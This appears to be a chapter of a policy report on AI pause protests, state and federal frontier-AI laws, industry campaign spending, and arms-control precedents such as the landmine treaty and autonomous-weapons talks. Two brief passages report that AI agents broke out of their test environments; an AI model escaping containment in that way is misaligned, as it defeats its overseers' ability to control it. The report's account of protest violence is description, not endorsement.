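The newer protest groups worry most about a danger from models that nobody has built, so no audit can measure it. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to demand a halt to the most dangerous frontier AI. The group took its name from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, and the institute is now its largest funder. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The British branch began the same year with two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. One of them, Joseph Miller, now runs the branch.

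PauseAI rejects law-breaking. Two former members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted civil disobedience and founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she "kicked them out." Stop AI members targeted OpenAI's offices, and a court barred Reichstadter from the premises.

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he asked the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI, to use its resources to help end the AI race through international negotiations, and to have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to put people at risk. Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later Anthropic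 had not publicly responded.

Within days, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in support of Reichstadter. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) quotes him as saying "we are in an emergency". Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued. Google DeepMind told reporters that safety had always been a priority, and did not take up the demand.

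Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did too, a more modest demand than Reichstadter's. Such a promise could help in an assurance game, where each side will cooperate if it expects the others to, and it would have required nothing of Google unless its rivals agreed. A year later Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, welcomed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down together. By then AI agents had broken out of their test environments and more than a thousand AI employees had signed a letter on pacing, so there is little reason to credit the hunger strike with his response.

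Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of Stop AI during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. In November 2025 callers told police he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. The 20-year-old accused of the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence and he had never been a member. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack.

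Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the groups critically, told Goldman that young and anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguishes people who campaign for a pause from those who want to destroy technology. He thinks that ignoring peaceful critics feeds resentment. Both could be right. One suspect is too little evidence to tell how often such talk leads to violence, but a group that tells people everyone may soon die has more reason than most to pay attention to who its followers are.

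The protests grew quickly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in a few days, and supporters demonstrated outside Downing Street. On the same day Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government should "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology and was ready to work with international partners. She was responding to the developers more than to the demonstrators, and she did not promise a pause.

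Two days later protesters rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October. Its partners included a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. About 1,000 people, most of them young, marched to Downing Street on 21 November to ask for a pause and international rules, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

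Some newer groups have other priorities. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug called another London march for 5 December over misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental damage from data centres. The group wants democratic control and regulation rather than a pause. A broad coalition can draw more people, but a minister could satisfy some of them with a copyright law without restricting the training of new models.

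### When protest changes opinion

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest where opinion is already moving. Some researchers get round this by using rain, which keeps people at home on the day of a march but should not otherwise affect how they vote a year or more later. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared American counties where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first large rallies of the conservative Tea Party movement, with counties that had the same chance of rain but stayed dry. They estimated that each additional protester won Republicans 7 to 14 more votes in the 2010 elections.

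If AI protests had the same effect as Tea Party protests, the thousand people who marched in London might add 7,000 to 14,000 votes. But many Tea Party supporters went on to organise locally, and they could vote for a party that had adopted their cause. British voters who want an AI pause have no such party.

Violence can reverse the effect of protest. Omar Wasow (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Nonviolent protests changed news coverage and opinion most when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, which may have decided that year's election.

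Disruptive but nonviolent tactics have a more mixed record. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2020) ran six experiments with about 3,400 participants, who read about or watched protests for causes such as animal rights and racial justice. Extreme tactics, such as blocking a road, made people less likely to identify with the protesters and less willing to support the movement. But in two experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found that a group's radical tactics, though not radical demands, made its moderate allies more popular.

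A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. Pollsters questioned 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, with the largest rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no control group, so other news could have caused the change.

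PauseAI's rule against law-breaking therefore looks sensible for its reputation, and Stop AI's civil disobedience may have made PauseAI more popular by comparison. An attack on an executive's house could damage both groups. None of these studies concerned AI. A change of a few points in public opinion also matters only if legislators can turn it into law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and RAISE

California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a planned state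 agency for frontier models and a threat of perjury charges, partly at Anthropic's request. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should handle national security risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that making developers liable for what others did with their open models would lead them to stop releasing such models, which would hurt university research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it judged models by their cost and size even though a small model in a dangerous setting might do more harm, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

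Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for a better approach, and they recommended transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

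| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
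| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

With SB 53, the advocates gave up the power that SB 1047 would have given courts to find a company's precautions inadequate. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it complies with SB 53. The penalties are also smaller. If the computing for a model cost $500 million, a first violation that caused harm could have cost its developer $50 million under SB 1047, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53.

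They got a law in exchange, whereas the vetoed bill protects nobody. Journalists, investors and courts can also hold a company to its published plans. A later legislature can add an audit to an existing law more easily than it can pass all of SB 1047 again, but legislators may regard the subject as settled.

The two states' laws weaken the complaint that companies face a patchwork of conflicting rules. Hochul's amendments made New York's law so similar to California's that a developer can write one framework for both. Some differences remain, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can meet both deadlines by keeping to the shorter one. The complaint is stronger against the hundreds of other state bills on hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes. Congress has considered overriding state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws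 from a budget bill.

### The industry's money

The month after that vote, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

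A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections. So the AI industry was spending both for and against the laws.

The two sides spent most heavily on Bores, who co-wrote RAISE and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that legislators who write AI laws could face expensive campaigns against them, but it had not gotten an opponent of such laws elected. Nobody knows how many votes its advertisements changed.

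By the autumn the AI groups had grown cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and campaign observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, $4.8 million according to Stan and nearly $4.1 million according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The Republican it backed, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

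White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That count is better evidence about cryptocurrency spending than about AI spending, because a single Senate race in Ohio drew more than $64 million of crypto money. Public First's record was also uneven. A Republican congressman it opposed in Colorado lost his seat, but a Republican it had helped through a primary in Alabama also lost.

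Stan reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 seats over the whole campaign. On election day voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. It was a good year for Democrats in general, so the losses don't prove that AI money repels voters. But the losses do make the groups' threat less frightening, and White points out that such groups depend on legislators being scared of them.

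### Washington since September 2026

Congress already had many AI proposals before Coxon resigned. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

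The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest and comes closest to what PauseAI asks for. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the list of precursors would outlaw AI that people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

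On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The text released that day said that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

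The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards, given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and required companies to report dangerous incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at imminent risk. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected, though Coxon's warning had alarmed him.

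Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. He was working on his own bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

The argument about China is weaker against Warner's bill than against a general pause. A company could keep training its next model while the board examined the last one, so a 45-day wait would delay products more than research. The delay would still matter if a rival was only weeks behind, or if the company needed the new model for its own research. An American ban on superintelligence without a Chinese one is much harder to defend against this argument, and most supporters of a ban accept that other countries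 would have to join.

Several things kept congressional leaders from acting. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump had called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" two weeks earlier and that Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also attributed the lack of consensus to the president's opposition. Members were also about to go home and campaign. The Accord gave Johnson another reason to wait. He praised the companies' statement of principles but promised no legislation. Senator Brian Schatz, who sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves.

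Some members of Congress doubted that it could pass anything so difficult. Republican senator Rick Scott said it had not even passed a budget. A bill on children's safety online had stalled repeatedly, although both parties supported it. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said. Neither Coxon's resignation nor the summer's break-outs had led Congress to act.

The Accord has had some effect since then. The White House task force that oversees it told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. California's advocates had dropped their demand for compulsory audits to get SB 53 passed. The Accord's audits are voluntary, and companies hire their own auditors and face no legal penalty for ignoring them.

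Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None would override stronger state laws. That is a large concession compared with an earlier debate, when industry mainly wanted a single national rule.

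The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strongest of the proposals and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which would give legal force to the common limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have only discussed.

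Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The draft's other weakness is that most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, though the government could order an emergency halt almost at once. Even if Trump signed the bill in January, the delayed measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

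## Advocates of international limits

A national law on AI leaves developers in other countries free to carry on, so some advocates want a treaty. Only governments can make treaties, but people without state power have influenced them by supplying technical knowledge, turning a general worry into a proposal for a specific ban, and finding a government willing to sponsor it. They have also needed either a forum where no single state could block the result or the consent of every state that could block it.

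### Linus Pauling and the test ban

In the 1950s, hydrogen bomb tests scattered radioactive dust around the world. In May 1957 Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon to draft an appeal for an international agreement to stop the tests. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, gathered signatures by post. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries who had signed.

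Pauling gave up the chairmanship of his department that year under pressure over his politics. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped collect signatures, and he refused, risking prison for contempt.

Commoner and others in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth in 1958 to measure strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that the body absorbs much like calcium. The survey gave parents a reason to care about tests thousands of miles away.

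The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing voluntarily that November, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. Negotiations on a complete ban stalled over inspections, because seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, they settled the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The three countries signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. On the day it came into force, the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize.

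The states' own interests explain much of this outcome. The three powers could keep developing weapons through underground tests, and the United States alone carried out roughly 700 more. Both superpowers also hoped to make it harder for other countries, particularly China, to build a bomb. China and France refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

The scientists' work better explains which tests governments banned. Pauling and the St Louis survey had publicised the harm from fallout, and the treaty greatly reduced fallout. Pauling had also hoped to slow the arms race, but the treaty barely slowed it.

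### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, worked for the American arms control agency in the summer of 1963. When he visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons, he asked why the country wanted them. He later recalled an officer answering that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to give up biological weapons, because a country that already had a nuclear arsenal gained little from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale.

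Meselson helped organise a petition to President Johnson on chemical and biological weapons. About 5,000 scientists had signed it by early 1967, but it did not change policy. Two years later Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. The government began a formal review of the weapons in May 1969, and Meselson sent Kissinger papers making his case.

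On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the US programme to defensive research. That July, Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from the more difficult subject of chemical weapons. The Soviet Union agreed to separate the two in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

Nixon had his own reasons. Germs act slowly and can drift back over the attacker's troops. He reportedly told a speechwriter that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. He also faced protests over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over an army nerve gas test that had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for the review. Meselson gave a strategic argument for the idea to officials who were already open to it, and his access to Kissinger probably mattered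 more than the 5,000 signatures.

The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years Meselson considered their account plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. A team led by Meselson then investigated in the city and showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Meselson had been right that the United States did not need biological weapons, but he had trusted the Soviet Union too much. The treaty gave nobody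 the power to check whether countries were complying.

### The landmine treaty

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Jody Williams coordinated it. Surgeons and mine-clearance workers supplied the evidence about farmers and children who had lost limbs years after a war ended. The campaign asked for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which was simpler to explain and check than rules on where armies could lay them.

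Governments first took up landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened its rules but did not ban mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria drafted the text. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew from the talks when it did not get them. In December, 122 states signed the ban.

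Sceptics say the signatories gave up a weapon they hardly needed. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts found that anti-personnel mines seldom made much military difference, and the campaign used it to win over defence ministries. Countries that expected to need mines often stayed out. India defended their use by states with long borders, and Cuba cited American hostility, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Egypt complained that the treaty came from outside the UN framework and did not oblige countries to clear mines they had laid abroad.

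The treaty still achieved a good deal. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed the number up again.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five of its neighbours to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a member leave during a war. The withdrawals support the sceptics' explanation, at least for these countries, which kept the ban until they thought they might have to fight Russia.

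### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, copied much of the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Governments held their first expert meeting on these weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the same convention that had failed to ban landmines.

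In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They warned that such weapons would need no rare materials and could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also compared themselves to biologists, most of whom had no wish to build biological weapons. The signers included Demis Hassabis, whose employer, Google, dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025.

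A formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres joined the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross in calling for new law. According to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

The General Assembly, where every country has one vote and none has a veto, has passed a resolution on these weapons each year since.

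| Vote of the full Assembly | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

These resolutions are not binding, and their sponsors kept the demands modest to attract votes. The 2024 resolution created a new UN forum on the subject, which Human Rights Watch welcomed in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In 2025 the sponsors only encouraged "further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots called extremely disappointing in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The United States supported the 2023 text but voted against the 2025 one, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained in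 all three votes.

Fear of Russia seems to have affected some votes here too. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine among the states that abstained in 2024. Ukraine has since suspended its participation in the landmine treaty, and the other four have left it. Of the five, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

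In Geneva, the Netherlands chaired the expert group and drafted elements of a possible agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of those elements in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of weakening the text.

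### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and a clear majority backed the proposal. But each of the 128 member states can block a decision. Even if each were 99 percent likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent.

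Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so the states met informally all week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the closing days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some details come from corridor conversations. But the sequence shows how a minority can use the rule to rewrite a proposal as well as reject it.

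By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the promised protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

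The states agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument "by consensus" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, so negotiations will not have begun by Guterres's 2026 deadline. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

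A majority vote would probably have had the opposite result. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they exceed the 86 needed for a two-thirds majority of its members.

### The objectors' case

At the UN in November 2023, Russia's delegate opposed both a treaty and a moratorium on autonomous weapons. He said that existing law already applies fully to them, and that they can outperform a human operator and reduce mistakes. He considered the expert group the right forum because it included the countries doing the research and balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The United States also opposed any process parallel to the group then, and in November 2026 it argued for voluntary norms.

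A drone that recognises an ambulance could spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot, but this supports rules on testing and reliability as much as it supports having no new rules. Existing law already requires attackers to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, though most governments at the conference held that it was not designed for automated targeting. Better accuracy doesn't answer the objection Egypt's delegate made in 2023, that an algorithm might work out what is legal but never what is ethical.

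Military interest is probably the stronger motive. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, as opponents of binding rules, and says armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Pete Hegseth calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Advocates of limits on autonomous weapons can't tell generals that they would be giving up very little, as landmine campaigners could, and the war in Ukraine makes the case for limits harder to argue each year.

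Countries can still reach consensus on a ban when the major powers can do without the weapon. In 1995 the same convention prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States had dropped its resistance shortly beforehand.

Some campaigners now want to negotiate outside the convention, as Axworthy did. Norway did the same for cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives, and its "Oslo Process" produced a treaty in 2008. Deen quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on the results of the next two years and on whether the states that want a treaty are willing to act.

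Such a treaty could pass without Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them. Its supporters hope stigma would restrain them anyway. This worked fairly well with landmines, since the United States used almost none for decades after refusing to sign the treaty banning them. Autonomy is much harder to stigmatise because it is harder to recognise than a landmine. The same drone may fly under human control in the morning and, after a software change, choose its own targets in the afternoon. Suppliers' contracts have the same difficulty. When Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, it could not see how the military used Claude.

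### The call for AI red lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

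The short text left governments to choose the limits, though its organisers suggested examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems that copy themselves without permission. Leaving the choice open helped people with different worries sign it, but postponed naming one thing and asking for a ban on it, the step that had made landmines a manageable subject. The call also did not name a forum for negotiations.

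By early December 2026 governments had made no such agreement. The General Assembly had come closest in December 2025, when it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand one of the suggested limits, human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, although the American, British and French governments had previously said they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

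The Assembly had also decided in August 2025, before the call, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Advocates can argue for red lines in both, but neither can adopt them.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Advocates of a treaty often cite nuclear weapons as proof that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons have a narrow purpose while AI has uses throughout the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison still provides useful concepts, shows what fails, and makes ambitious proposals acceptable to discuss.

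The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the most useful warning. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would make American dominance permanent. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. A cap on AI that took effect while American companies were ahead would look to China much like the Baruch Plan. An agreement might stand a better chance once both sides feared the same outcome, such as losing control of their own systems.

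Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb made officials take seriously ideas they would normally have dismissed, including giving up a national monopoly, though the post-war proposals still failed. Advocates of international limits on AI who have a draft ready when an accident happens may likewise get a hearing they could not get before it.

Limits on AI training would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. Scientists could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from another continent, so the 1963 test ban treaty worked without inspectors, but training a model releases nothing that a foreign laboratory can sample. Several proposals would therefore control advanced chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres are difficult to hide. However, chips have far more harmless uses than plutonium, and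 a limit on them would need frequent revision because better training methods let developers get more capability from the same number of chips.

AI also differs from nuclear testing in who owns it. The three governments that signed the test ban in 1963 also ran the test programmes. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that one index tracked. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to pass laws to make its companies comply, and it would face the kind of opposition that weakened California's bill. The Montreal Protocol may be a closer precedent because it restricted products that private companies made, though DuPont had substitutes to sell.

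Hatz's defence of the analogy is a little generous. If a nuclear policy counts as a useful lesson whether it would succeed or fail for AI, almost any comparison would count as useful. Nuclear history is more useful for working out what advocates would have to arrange, such as a way to detect cheating and terms a rival could accept, than for judging whether they could arrange it. The biological weapons ban is in some ways the closer warning, because its signatories promised to give up work that can be done in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and one of them secretly expanded that work.

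## When dissent changes a decision

The campaigners against landmines and the biologists behind the halt on recombinant DNA both asked for something narrow and found officials willing to take it up, though their aims and opponents differed. These two conditions and six others might explain why some dissenters and advocates change a decision while others only draw attention to it.

### Fourteen cases compared

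The table compares seven disputes over AI with seven older ones. Dissenters have formal authority if they could legally block the decision, and scarce skills if the organisation would have struggled for months to replace them. Evidence is checkable if outsiders could have tested it at the time. A demand is affordable if the organisation could accept it and still pursue its main plans. Allies are people in government or the press who take up the dissenters' case, and a rival is anyone else ready to do what the dissenters oppose. "Part" means a condition held only partly.

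| Case | Formal authority | Scarce skills | Checkable evidence | Specific, affordable demand | Allies | Recent shock | Few decision-makers | No ready rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb petitions, 1945 | No | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Delayed, then stopped |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Delayed, then conditions |
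| CFCs, 1974–87 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Conditions |
| "Star Wars" pledge, 1985–86 | No | No | Part | No | Yes | No | No | No | Unchanged, on the public agenda |
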